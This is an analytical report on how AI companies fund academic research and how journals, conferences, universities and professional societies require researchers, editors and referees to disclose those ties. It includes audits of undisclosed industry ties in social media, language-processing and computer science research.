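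The tobacco industry's research council claimed to support independent work on smoking and health. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and the council rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. It did fund research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, but the choice of what to fund drew attention away from the harms of smoking.

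Abdalla and Abdalla have weaker evidence about technology companies than about tobacco. Litigation brought out internal documents that showed the tobacco industry's motives, and no comparable documents exist for technology companies' grants. The closest evidence is leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that grants to academics go through similar checks, but they do not show this, and they say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence universities. They acknowledge that most people consider technology companies beneficial overall, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to establish than a death from smoking. Colleagues had assured them that peer review was protection enough, and they kept the comparison with tobacco partly because it provokes a strong reaction.

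The comparison is most useful as a reminder that a company can fund good research and still bias a field. Google itself accepted that funding matters when it questioned the research of an organisation that had criticised it because Oracle, a rival, had funded the organisation.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed laws by insisting on more evidence, and that similar demands could delay laws on AI. If so, a lab could benefit from funding research whatever the results, as long as governments waited for them before passing laws.

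The comparison with tobacco funding is least convincing for research into harm. The tobacco council refused to fund proposals in which researchers acknowledged that tobacco was dangerous, whereas frontier labs pay outsiders to study the dangers of AI. OpenAI has funded academic work on safety, and Anthropic's economic fund is based on the assumption that AI may put people out of work.

However, research on a product's dangers does not always hurt the company that sells it. Kumar suggests that AI companies may fund research on existential risk because it supports the impression that their technology is historically powerful. By contrast, evidence that cigarettes were dangerous would not have made people buy more of them. A lab's willingness to fund research on catastrophic risk is therefore only modest evidence that it tolerates criticism. Its response to studies of present failures would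 be more informative, because a finding that a chatbot harms teenagers, or that it does not make workers more productive, has no such benefit for the company.

### Whether academics already lean against AI

Kumar accepts that philosophers with ties to AI companies have a conflict of interest but doubts that it matters much. He argues that most work in AI ethics is negative about AI, partly because journals are more likely to publish criticism of AI than praise, and funders reward philosophers for identifying ethical problems. He adds that academics have personal reasons to dislike AI, which has made their teaching harder and may threaten their status. He therefore thinks a few enthusiasts with company funding would make the literature more balanced. Kumar describes himself as enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry. The John Templeton Foundation and a research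 consortium supported his essay.

He was responding to a campaign for disclosure by the philosophers of science O'Connor and Callender. Their post, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, called on philosophy journals to require authors to declare industry ties. In the comments below it, Craig Callender replied that a biased minority can be enough to influence policy. Public and nonprofit funders paid for most of the research linking smoking to lung cancer, but the tobacco industry still delayed action. A handful of scientists likewise had a large effect on climate policy, because industry used their work in congressional hearings and the press.

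Kumar answered that he was addressing only the claim that industry-funded work was flooding the literature. He still thought academics' professional and social incentives distorted philosophy more than company money did, and in the opposite direction.

The two arguments are compatible, because Kumar is mainly concerned with the balance of the literature and Callender with the part that reaches policymakers. Callender's point matters more for regulation, but it depends on industry-funded work receiving disproportionate attention. There is some evidence of this in a neighbouring field, social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties had about twice the impact of others on average, including more references in policy documents. They could not tell whether the ties were the cause.

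Kumar's objection also applies better to philosophy than to computer science. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Professional incentives in that field may favour the companies. Even for philosophy, Kumar gives no count to support his claim that the vast majority of work is negative.

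### What each mechanism would look like

If funded papers are more favourable to a lab than unfunded ones, the money may have changed the researchers' judgment, or the lab may have chosen researchers who already held favourable views. Comparing the papers alone cannot show which happened. An observer would need to follow the same researchers from before the tie began until after it ended.

| Mechanism | What an observer would see | What else could explain it |
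|---|---|---|
| Motivated judgment | The same researcher reaches more favourable conclusions after the tie begins, mainly where the evidence is ambiguous, and believes them in private | The researcher has learned more about the product, or the product has improved |
| Industrial selection | Funded researchers' views and methods stay the same, but they publish more and train more students; the company drops those whose results become unwelcome | The company funds the most capable researchers, who would have flourished anyway |
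| Industrial distraction | Funded papers hold up when others check them, but they cluster around questions that do not threaten the product | Those questions are easier to study or matter more |
| Dependence on access | Studies that need a lab's permission are milder than studies of models anyone can buy, and critics lose access more often than others | Researchers with better access correct mistakes that outsiders make |
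| Caution about a future employer | Academics who might want a job go easier on all the labs that could hire them, most of all when labs are hiring heavily | People who want to work at labs already think well of them |

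## What disclosure rules require

Studying these effects requires knowing which academics have ties to which labs. Most of that information comes from the academics themselves, who disclose it under separate rules set by journals, conferences, universities, funders and learned societies. Authors generally have to disclose more than referees do, and some conferences define referees' conflicts of interest without mentioning shares or grants.

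### Journals

The best-known science journals require authors to publish a competing-interests statement declaring ties that readers might think relevant. The statement covers the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. A professor who stopped consulting for a lab three and a half years before submitting a paper would have to declare the work in *PNAS* and *Science* but not in *Nature*. The time limits don't affect shares that an author still owns, because these are a current interest regardless of when the author acquired them.

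Publishers also start the disclosure period from different dates. In its *Competing Interests* policy, Springer asks for interests from the three years before the research began. If a team began a project in January 2025 and submitted a paper in June 2026, Springer would ask about ties since January 2022, while a journal that counted back three years from submission would ask only about ties since June 2023. Springer also wants authors to declare older interests that people could reasonably think had influenced the work, so authors have to guess what other people would think.

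*Nature*'s policy covers research funding, employment, shares, consulting fees and patents. It applies to an author's past, present and expected jobs, so a professor who had accepted a job at a lab would have to declare it. *Science* also requires disclosure of political, religious and other beliefs that might interfere with an unbiased publication process, according to a passage that the philosopher Patrick Lin quoted in a comment on the post by O'Connor and Callender. Most such beliefs would be ordinary interests rather than conflicts of interest under Bero and Grundy's tests. Lin also noted that neither journal's policy mentions travel expenses.

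Authors may disagree about which companies are relevant to a paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat a tie to one company as disclosable even if the paper is about a competitor's product, since the findings could affect both companies. By that reasoning, a professor with a Google grant should declare it in a paper about ChatGPT, but one who read the rules more narrowly could leave it out in good faith.

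Some publishers also require editors and reviewers to disclose their interests. PLOS's *Competing interests* policy requires authors, editors and reviewers to declare interests from the past five years. PLOS may reject a manuscript if someone fails to do so, and it issues a public notice if the omission is discovered after publication. Under the Royal Society's *Authorship and competing interests* policy, referees declare their interests when they return their report. The review is already written by then, so an editor who thinks the conflict is serious has to discount it or find another referee.

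Editors face stricter rules in medicine. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, which many medical journals follow, states that editors who make final decisions should step aside if they have a potential conflict. It also recommends that editors regularly publish their disclosures. If journals that publish AI research did the same, readers could find out whether an editor had ties to a lab, although referees would remain anonymous.

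Recusal rules need enforcement. Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023), in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*, analysed half a million papers from six publishers, looking for editors who handled papers by recent collaborators or colleagues at the same institution. Some publishers discourage this and others forbid it. Anyone can check these connections against public records, but a publisher would find it much harder to enforce a similar rule about shares.

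### Machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. These venues differ widely in what they ask authors to disclose.

NeurIPS has the most detailed requirements. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* tells authors to publish two lists, each covering the 36 months before submission:

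- **Funding** means any outside support for the work itself, including donated hardware and cloud computing.
- **Competing interests** are financial relationships with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, however small the sum. The examples include part-time jobs, sabbaticals, lecture fees and travel support.

A professor who tested Claude with free credits from Anthropic would have to name the company. It is less clear whether authors must disclose shares. Shares are a financial relationship by any ordinary meaning, but all the examples involve jobs, payments or donations, and the form covers "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid". Shares that pay no dividend bring in no revenue until the owner sells them, so an author could honestly conclude that they do not count.

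Authors add their lists of sponsors only after NeurIPS has accepted a paper, because submissions are anonymous and the sponsors' names might reveal who wrote the paper. Referees therefore decide whether to recommend a paper without seeing who funded it.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose financial conflicts, such as industry funding, when they submit a paper. ICLR merely encourages authors to add an ethics statement if they think their paper raises questions under its code of ethics. It lists conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the possible topics, but an author who sees no problem with a lab's grant need not mention it.

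Since June 2024, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) has required authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships "confidentially" when they submit a paper. Conference organisers may therefore know about ties that readers never hear of. The policy was already in force in early 2025, when Bosten and Kleinberg observed that ACL had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors, even though the same people had to declare their interests when they published in journals. ACL approved three further versions of the policy in 2025 and kept the disclosures confidential.

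Two later changes have made ACL papers more transparent, but neither requires authors to publish their financial ties. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL conferences, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that each accepted paper would appear with a checklist covering topics such as data, evaluation and computing costs. The announcement does not mention funding. An author might report how much computing an experiment required without revealing that a lab had paid for it. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has also required every author to maintain a profile listing past affiliations and any conflicts of interest. ACL has still not adopted the simple statement or checkbox that Bosten and Kleinberg proposed.

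### How conferences screen referees

Large conferences use software to keep referees away from papers by people they know. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors and referees to list their affiliations from the past three years on OpenReview, the website that manages submissions. These include consulting that takes up at least a fifth of someone's time. If a referee and an author both list the same organisation as a conflict, the referee cannot see the paper. Referees must also declare relatives, close personal relationships, doctoral supervisors and students, and anyone they have written a research paper with in the past three years.

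ICML based its 2026 rules on an earlier NeurIPS version, but asks people to list whole organisations more sparingly. It generally asks them to record internships and collaborations as ties to particular people. A recent intern at OpenAI might therefore be able to referee a paper by a different team there.

Neither conference includes grants, gifts, compute credits or shares in its definition of a referee's conflicts. Both let people report any other conflict that would seriously compromise fairness, and hide it from everyone except the organisers. A shareholder could use this option, but the instructions don't suggest doing so.

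ACL's policy, last updated in July 2026, defines conflicts more broadly. A referee has a conflict if they share an employer with an author, or have supervised, studied under or collaborated with one in the past five years. They also have one if "any other circumstances" could bias their evaluation. Owning shares in the company behind a paper would meet that description, and Cahill and colleagues state that referees who identify a conflict should decline the paper. But the software cannot detect shareholdings, so the rule depends on referees to recognise the conflict and disclose it.

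The NeurIPS and ICML definitions have another gap, because they cover a referee's ties to a paper's authors but not to the company the paper is about. Suppose a student with no ties to industry finds an easy way to defeat a lab's safety filter. A professor who consults for the lab could referee the student's paper without triggering the standard checks. The professor would have a reason to be harsh on a paper that might embarrass a client.

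### Universities and federal funders

American universities collect financial information that journals never see, largely because federal funders require it. Since 2012, the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has required researchers on projects it funds to report significant financial interests to their universities. For a publicly traded company, they must report payments from the past year and current shareholdings if these together exceed $5,000. For an unlisted company, they must report any shares. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, has traditionally set the threshold at $10,000, or ownership of more than 5 percent of a company.

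These thresholds apply to personal income and wealth. A grant that a lab pays to a university generally does not count as the professor's financial interest, even if the professor's research depends on it. The federal rules also apply only to people who seek or receive money from those funders. An economist or philosopher without a federal grant has to follow only the university's policy, which may be stricter or looser.

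University officials review the reports, decide whether an interest could affect the research and, if so, draw up a plan to manage the conflict. For research funded by the Public Health Service, the university must tell the funder about any conflict it identifies and give the public basic details of senior researchers' conflicts, online or on request. NSF normally hears only about conflicts that the university cannot manage. If officials decide that an interest creates no conflict, outsiders may never learn that the interest exists.

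Nathan Walker, a scholar at Rutgers University, publicly disclosed that he was a paid consultant for OpenAI from April 2024 to July 2025. He provided expertise in constitutional law, human rights and education to help make its models safe and accurate. According to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's page *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI*, he also disclosed the work to the university's conflict-of-interest office, which evaluated it. The page describes the consulting as unrelated to his university responsibilities and states that it created no conflict with the lab's research or teaching.

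The lab disclosed more than federal rules would normally require, although it did not give Walker's fee or the office's reasoning. The university's review does not determine what he should tell a journal. If he submitted a paper about OpenAI's models to *Science* before July 2030, the journal's five-year rule would still require him to declare the consulting.

### Economists and competition lawyers

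The economics profession adopted stronger disclosure rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics accused prominent economists of not disclosing ties to banks. The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to name any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years. They must also disclose in-kind support, such as access to data, and any outside party's right to review the paper before they circulate it.

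Under these requirements, an academic who joined OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange and published in one of the association's journals would probably have to disclose that OpenAI provided money and usage data and reviewed the draft. A reader of a NeurIPS paper would learn about the money but might not learn about the review, because the conference's disclosure statement covers only financial ties.

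Members of the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) study monopolies and mergers, subjects in which large technology companies have a stake. The society recently updated its 2018 disclosure policy, and two of its drafters, Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, explained the new version to ProMarket. Members must disclose relevant funding in their research, and the guidelines also cover talks, press interviews and social media. ASCOLA encourages members to ask conference organisers to begin with a round of disclosures, and it suggests that journals require disclosure from editors and referees too.

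ASCOLA allows people with company funding to speak at its events. Monti told ProMarket that universities in many countries are chronically short of money and should encourage outside funding, as long as academics disclose it. He would reconsider if journals filled with funded papers that all favoured the same position. But by then a company could already have shaped the field through industrial selection, and editors who judged papers one at a time might not notice.

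### The campaign in philosophy

Philosophy has had few disclosure rules, partly because companies seldom funded the field. In a 2026 open letter, O'Connor and Callender called on philosophy journals to require conflict of interest disclosures. O'Connor told *Science* that ties between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in the previous five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

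Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the main demands. Authors would declare jobs, consulting, grants and investments that could reasonably appear related to their research. They would also declare several ties that involve no payment:

- current and former professional affiliations
- unpaid writing or consulting
- free access to data or models
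- close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies

The proposal is unusually well suited to research on frontier AI because it covers access to models. A philosopher who had studied an unreleased model by arrangement with a lab would have to disclose this, even if no money was involved.

The letter had about 170 signatories when O'Connor and Callender wrote about it on the philosophy website Daily Nous. In the comments, a representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* promised that its editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions the following month.

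Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden on authors. He said he could not work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over the previous 20 years, and he asked whether an expenses-paid invitation to an AI conference would count as a tie. He accepted that journalists treat free travel as a conflict but knew of no academic discipline that did.

O'Connor replied that the effort involved did not justify leaving industry influence hidden. She believed typical policies, including the rules for professors in California, already covered paid travel. Lin, who also teaches there, disagreed. As he understood the rules, most professors need not report a trip unless it is part of a research grant. Callender recalled that drug companies had once courted doctors with trips to places such as the Bahamas, and suggested that lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii, open only to opponents of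 regulation, would raise similar concerns.

Existing rules address part of Lin's objection. NeurIPS gives travel support as an example of a competing interest, so at least one major AI conference expects authors to declare it. It asks only about the previous 36 months, so authors don't have to reconstruct two decades of travel. Another commenter proposed a public register where each academic would list their interests once and update them as they changed. Authors could then refer readers to the register instead of filling in a new form for every paper.

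Lin was also concerned that governments or members of the public could use the information against academics in unintended ways. A journal could reduce this risk by asking only about ties relevant to the paper, but authors would then have more discretion over what to leave out.

### One referee under different rules

A hypothetical professor owns $20,000 of shares in an unlisted frontier lab and received $15,000 of compute credits from it last year, but has never worked for the lab or written a paper with its staff. A conference or journal asks the professor to referee a paper in which the lab's employees report that their new safety method works. The table shows how the rules would apply to this review, and what the professor would have to declare as the author of a paper about the lab's models.

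| Rules | As a referee | As an author |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | The listed conflicts do not include either tie | Must name the credits; the position on shares is unclear |
| ICML | The listed conflicts do not include either tie | Must disclose financial conflicts when submitting |
| ICLR | The guidance on ethics statements does not cover referees' finances | May mention the ties in an ethics statement |
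| ACL | Must decline if the ties could cause bias | Must tell the organisers in confidence |
| PLOS | Must declare both ties | Must declare both ties |
| American Economic Association | The disclosure policy is mainly for authors | Must disclose the lab's support, which exceeds $10,000 |
| Proposed philosophy rules | The letter does not ask referees to disclose | Would have to declare both ties |
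| US Public Health Service | The university learns about the shares if the professor has relevant funding, but the conference or journal does not | The same |

At NeurIPS or ICML, the professor could recommend the paper without breaking an explicit rule. But another professor with no financial tie to the lab could not referee it after writing a different paper with one of the paper's authors two years earlier. Co-authorship may well bias a referee, but it is hard to see why it should matter more than $20,000 of shares. The rules probably differ because software can find co-authors in publication records but cannot look up someone's investments.

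A conference could close much of this gap by adding a field to each referee's profile for companies in which they hold shares or from which they have received money or computing power. The software could then exclude referees from reviewing those companies' papers. The field could stay private, as some personal conflicts already do. Excluding referees from papers that outside authors write about those companies would be harder, because the organisers would have to record which companies' products each paper evaluates.

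### Measures beyond disclosure

Some philosophers support disclosure but worry that stricter rules might follow. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked O'Connor and Callender whether they also wanted journals to reject papers with industry funding. Callender replied that the letter sought only transparency, although he thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco and public health. Kumar then asked why AI should be treated differently if Callender believed it was no less harmful than tobacco or oil. There are several options between requiring only disclosure and rejecting industry-funded papers.

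Universities could require a special review of gifts from AI labs. Callender pointed out that the University of California can accept tobacco money, but that this triggers an additional review. A similar process for AI companies would subject unrestricted gifts to some of the scrutiny that research contracts already receive. It would also delay small awards, so a university might reserve it for large gifts or for recipients who evaluate the donor's models.

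Recusal is the simplest remedy for a referee, but it becomes harder as ties spread. ACL acknowledges that growing collaboration has made its conflict rules hard to enforce strictly. It prefers to move a paper to another subject area if a chair of the original area has a conflict. Because this would affect so many papers, it also lets a paper stay if another chair without a conflict takes over and the conflicted chair cannot see the reviews.

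Selling shares, unlike disclosing them, removes the financial interest. Federal rules for health research list selling among the ways a university can manage a conflict. Selling can be difficult if the lab is not publicly traded or restricts when shareholders may sell. It also doesn't address a professor's hope of returning to the lab or loyalty to former colleagues.

Universities could also give less weight to heavily conflicted research when deciding promotions. Andy Shi, managing editor of ProMarket, raised this proposal from a study by Barrios and colleagues. Eben was sceptical of formal discounts because nobody has a sound way to measure how much a particular tie should count. A fixed discount would also penalise careful researchers along with biased ones, and could encourage academics to hide their funding.

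Under pooled funding, several companies pay into a common fund, and other people decide which academics receive the money. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a fund for AI safety research, with an outside organisation to run it and further contributions from philanthropists. Recipients have less reason to please any one donor, but they may still avoid work that would offend all of them. Pooling also achieves little if the companies control the selection. The tobacco industry's research council was a joint fund too, and the projects it chose drew attention away from the harms of smoking.

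The most demanding proposals concern people who audit labs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

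*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protections for evaluators who work inside a lab. The lab and the evaluators would agree on terms for independence before work began. The lab could remove sensitive information from the report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. The paper notes that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with outside testing of AI, has endorsed such assessments and outlined minimum conditions for their credibility. OpenAI's published terms for economists are much less specific about what its reviewers may change.

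Brundage and colleagues would also impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. If universities applied the same rule to professors on leave, a professor returning from a year at a lab could not immediately evaluate its models, and one who had evaluated a lab's models could not immediately take a job there. The second restriction would address the hope of a future job, which almost no disclosure rule covers. Both restrictions would make it harder to find qualified evaluators, because many of the people best able to test a new model have recently worked for the company that built it.

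## Audits of published papers: how many ties go undisclosed

Journals have few formal ways to check whether authors follow disclosure rules, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Outsiders can check some declarations against public records of who has funded, employed or worked with the authors. The most thorough check of this kind covers research on social media, which is relevant here partly because two of the companies involved, Google and Meta, are also frontier AI labs.

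### Social media research

For their 2026 audit, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 papers about social media, by 1,210 authors, from seven leading journals. They searched open data for ties between the authors and four companies through funding, employment or collaboration (writing a paper with company staff). They treated a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's policy. The sample was small enough for them to verify every tie by hand.

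The audit found disclosable ties in 49 percent of the papers (about 145). Readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20 percent of all the papers (about 59). Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent (about 95) had a disclosable tie.

Readers could therefore learn very little from a declaration of no competing interests. In the whole sample, 49 percent of papers had a tie, compared with 42 percent of the papers that declared no competing interests. If authors had declared every tie, the second figure would have been zero.

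The 95 papers make up 32 percent of the sample, matching the headline of the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Joe Bak-Coleman told *Science* that journals should audit all the social media research they have published and issue corrections where authors broke the rules. The team also suggested that authors without ties replace the stock phrase about competing interests with a statement that no social media company has funded, employed or collaborated with them.

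An earlier, cruder check also suggested that ties go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted in a 2025 article that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships. A search of OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, found only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged the company's money. This is weak evidence because it compares a count of people with a count of papers. Some recipients may have published nothing from their award, and others several papers. The blog also leaves out grants that Meta made informally, without an open competition.

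### Whether authors broke the rules

The 42 percent figure includes papers whose authors did not clearly break a rule. Collaboration was the most common tie in the audit, and journals' policies are vague about whether authors must declare it.

Springer's examples of non-financial interests for authors include advisory boards and mentoring, but not past papers written with a company's staff. PNAS's 2020 policy required authors to disclose "any association" that others could reasonably perceive as a competing interest, but it set a specific limit on collaboration, 48 months, only for reviewers. A professor who had written a paper with two Meta researchers three years earlier could have read either policy and, in good faith, declared nothing.

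There is still a good case for counting collaboration as a tie, because an academic who hopes for another joint project has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Springer treats joint papers as a possible source of bias in editors, who should not handle a manuscript if they have published with one of its authors. If a past joint paper can bias an editor's view of a co-author's manuscript, it can probably also bias an author's view of a co-author's employer.

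Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that the norms are unclear. They write that most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but that authors differ over whether to declare past funding, special access to data and collaboration. The 42 percent figure is best read as a measure of how often a statement of "no competing interests" leaves out something a reader might want to know. A count limited to money and jobs would probably be lower, but it would be stronger evidence of rule-breaking.

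### What public records miss

The audit probably undercounts ties, because public records captured only about 14 percent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs.

The true number of papers with ties cannot be seven times higher, because the audit already found ties in half the sample. The 14 percent applies to single years of funding, and the team needed to find only one tie to count a paper. Suppose a company funded an author in three of the years that a journal asks about, and each year had a 14 percent chance of appearing in public records. The chance of at least one appearing is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36 percent. Joint papers are also much easier to find than grants, since they are published. Some of the missing grants must have gone to authors whom the team had already linked to a company in another way.

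The 49 percent is therefore a minimum, and nobody can say how far above it the true figure lies.

The audit also treats very different ties alike, so one small award to one of a paper's authors counts as much as a decade at Meta. Outsiders cannot easily rank the cases by seriousness, because the team withheld its data and the core of its code, either of which could have identified individuals. It published detailed descriptions of its statistical models instead.

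### A few authors with many ties

The top 10 percent of authors, about 120 people, accounted for 79 percent of the years of company ties that the team found. The audit does not show that half of social media researchers have ties to these companies.

A small group of authors with ties can affect a large share of papers because most papers have several authors. If one author in ten had a tie and authors teamed up at random, a paper with five authors would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.9⁵). In practice, authors do not team up at random, and those with the most ties may also publish the most.

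This concentration makes declarations easier to check. A journal could start with the small number of authors who have long relationships with companies, and it would cover most of the funding and collaboration that public records reveal. Editors would also have many independent reviewers to choose from, although the best-known experts might not be among them.

### Editors and reviewers

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that 34 percent of the papers' academic editors and about 30 percent of the reviewers whose names were public also had ties.

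The journals may have known about some of these ties. PNAS requires editors and reviewers to disclose competing interests when it asks them to evaluate a manuscript, but readers do not normally see these disclosures. Journals may also have seen no reason to ask about companies. Liu and colleagues found no consensus on which links between editors and authors amount to a conflict of interest, though recent collaboration and a shared institution are among the most commonly mentioned. An editor who had received a Meta grant could handle a paper about Facebook without having either link to its authors.

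The team estimated that about 80 percent of the papers had involved at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. The team could only estimate this figure because most reviewers are anonymous. A rough calculation shows how it can be so high when no single group exceeds 50 percent. The calculation treats the audit's percentages as the chances that a typical paper has a tie in each group, and assumes that ties in one group are unrelated to ties in another.

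| Condition | Chance of meeting it | Papers still free of ties |
|---|---|---|
| No author has a tie | 51% | 51% |
| The editor has no tie | 66% | 34% |
| The first reviewer has no tie | 70% | 24% |
| The second reviewer has no tie | 70% | 16% |

With two reviewers, the calculation gives 16 percent of papers with no ties, slightly below the team's estimate of one in five. Ties probably cluster in practice. If editors with ties tend to handle papers by authors with ties, or choose reviewers from the same circle, several ties will fall on the same paper, leaving more papers with none.

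The figure for reviewers is the least certain part of the estimate, because reviewers whose names are public may differ from anonymous ones. In 2020, for example, PNAS published reviewers' names when a member of the National Academy of Sciences submitted their own paper and chose its reviewers. Reviewers chosen this way might have more or fewer ties to industry than those an independent editor would pick.

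The 80 percent estimate also doesn't measure how serious the ties were. A paper by four independent academics would count if one reviewer had coauthored a paper with a Google employee a few years earlier, even if that reviewer had no effect on the paper. The estimate is more useful for judging how hard it would be for journals to fill every role with people who have no ties.

Some organisations ask reviewers about their ties. RAND, a research institute, published *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had declared financial and institutional interests. RAND required reviewers to disclose anything that could bias them and used only people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. After the reviewers had read the authors' full declaration, RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured parties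 with a stake in the results. Journals could do the same for papers about a lab's models, with little extra work beyond finding suitable reviewers.

### Language-processing research

The largest count in AI covers papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded papers published from 2000 to 2024 by the conferences, workshops and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They sorted authors' printed affiliations into companies and non-profit institutions by searching for terms such as "Ltd", "University" and the names of well-known firms. After removing duplicate collections and papers with missing or garbled affiliations, they had 58,687 papers.

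Of these papers, 27.65 percent had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below 25 percent between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP (35 percent) and ACL (32 percent), two of the field's leading conferences, and lowest at workshops (18 percent). Company authors alone wrote 1,574 papers, so about nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from a university or another non-profit institution.

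These figures measure how closely the field works with companies. They are not evidence of concealment, because a printed company affiliation is a disclosure. The method misses the ties that the social media audit looked for. A professor who lists only a university counts as an academic, even if they have a large Google grant or own shares in OpenAI. The count also includes all companies, so it cannot show how many of the ties involve frontier labs.

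Larger teams may explain part of the increase. Bosten and Kleinberg report that the average ACL paper had 3.4 authors in 2018 and 4.9 in 2024. If 8 percent of all authors worked for companies and were spread across papers at random, 22 percent of papers with three authors would have at least one company author, compared with 34 percent of papers with five. The share of papers with company authors could rise by half even if the share of authors who work for companies stayed the same. The real effect is probably smaller, because company authors tend to write papers together. Counting authors as well as papers would show how much of the rise reflects closer ties.

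The findings still help in judging disclosure rules. If a third of papers in a field have a visible company author, organisers cannot treat conflicts of interest as rare. Many of the academics on those papers will later review work by the same companies, and co-authorship is one of the few ties that conference software can detect.

### Computer science professors

Abdalla and Abdalla instead counted people. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They first counted professors who had won grants or awards from these companies. A broader count added professors who had worked for one of them, including as interns or consultants, or had received funding from one for their graduate studies.

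For almost half the professors, the websites contained too little information to tell whether they had a link, and the published percentages exclude them. The last column below gives the possible range for the whole group, from none of the excluded professors having a link to all of them having one.

| Group and type of link | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range for the whole group |
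|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All professors, any financial link | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Authors on AI ethics, grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Authors on AI ethics, any financial link | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The true figures may be lower than the shares of known cases, because professors have good reason to advertise an award from Google but little reason to state that they have never had one. A professor with an empty or outdated website is therefore counted as unknown, while a single listed award is enough to count a professor as funded. But Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, so they would have counted a professor who left out a company grant as having none.

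The finding about AI ethics attracted attention because 32 of the 33 authors with known histories had some financial link to the industry. However, the group is small, and the definition of a financial link is broad. It has no time limit, so it includes a summer internship 20 years earlier, which few journals would ask authors to declare. Abdalla and Abdalla chose this definition because they think long exposure to companies' views can influence researchers without their noticing. They say they do not question anyone's integrity.

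They also examined commentaries on the social effects of AI that *Nature* and *Science* had published since 2015. Of the 17 they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. They did not report how many of those authors had declared the link.

These counts are now mainly of historical interest because they date from 2020, before Anthropic existed and before most of the current programmes for academics. The four universities were also among the richest in funding and computing power, so their professors may have had more company support than most. Nobody appears to have repeated the counts since ChatGPT was released.

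Counts of authors and professors also leave out the money companies give to the conferences where researchers present their work. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites the criticism that machine learning conferences almost always have industry sponsors. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015, and that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had always had such a sponsor.

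### AI safety and alignment papers

No published audit appears to have checked whether papers on AI safety or alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) disclose their authors' ties. The closest is a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which assesses the quality of evidence and does not count authors' ties. Navaie, of Lancaster University, scored ten alignment papers on five measures, and no second person checked the scores. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim.

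With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. The result is still relevant to conflicts of interest, because when nobody else has tested a claim, readers have to rely more on the judgment of the people who made it, and it matters more whether those people had a stake in the answer. Navaie has proposed a code of practice for the field that would require authors to name all funding and conflicts. A larger study is in progress, with two people scoring each of at least 30 papers, but its five measures do not include financial ties.

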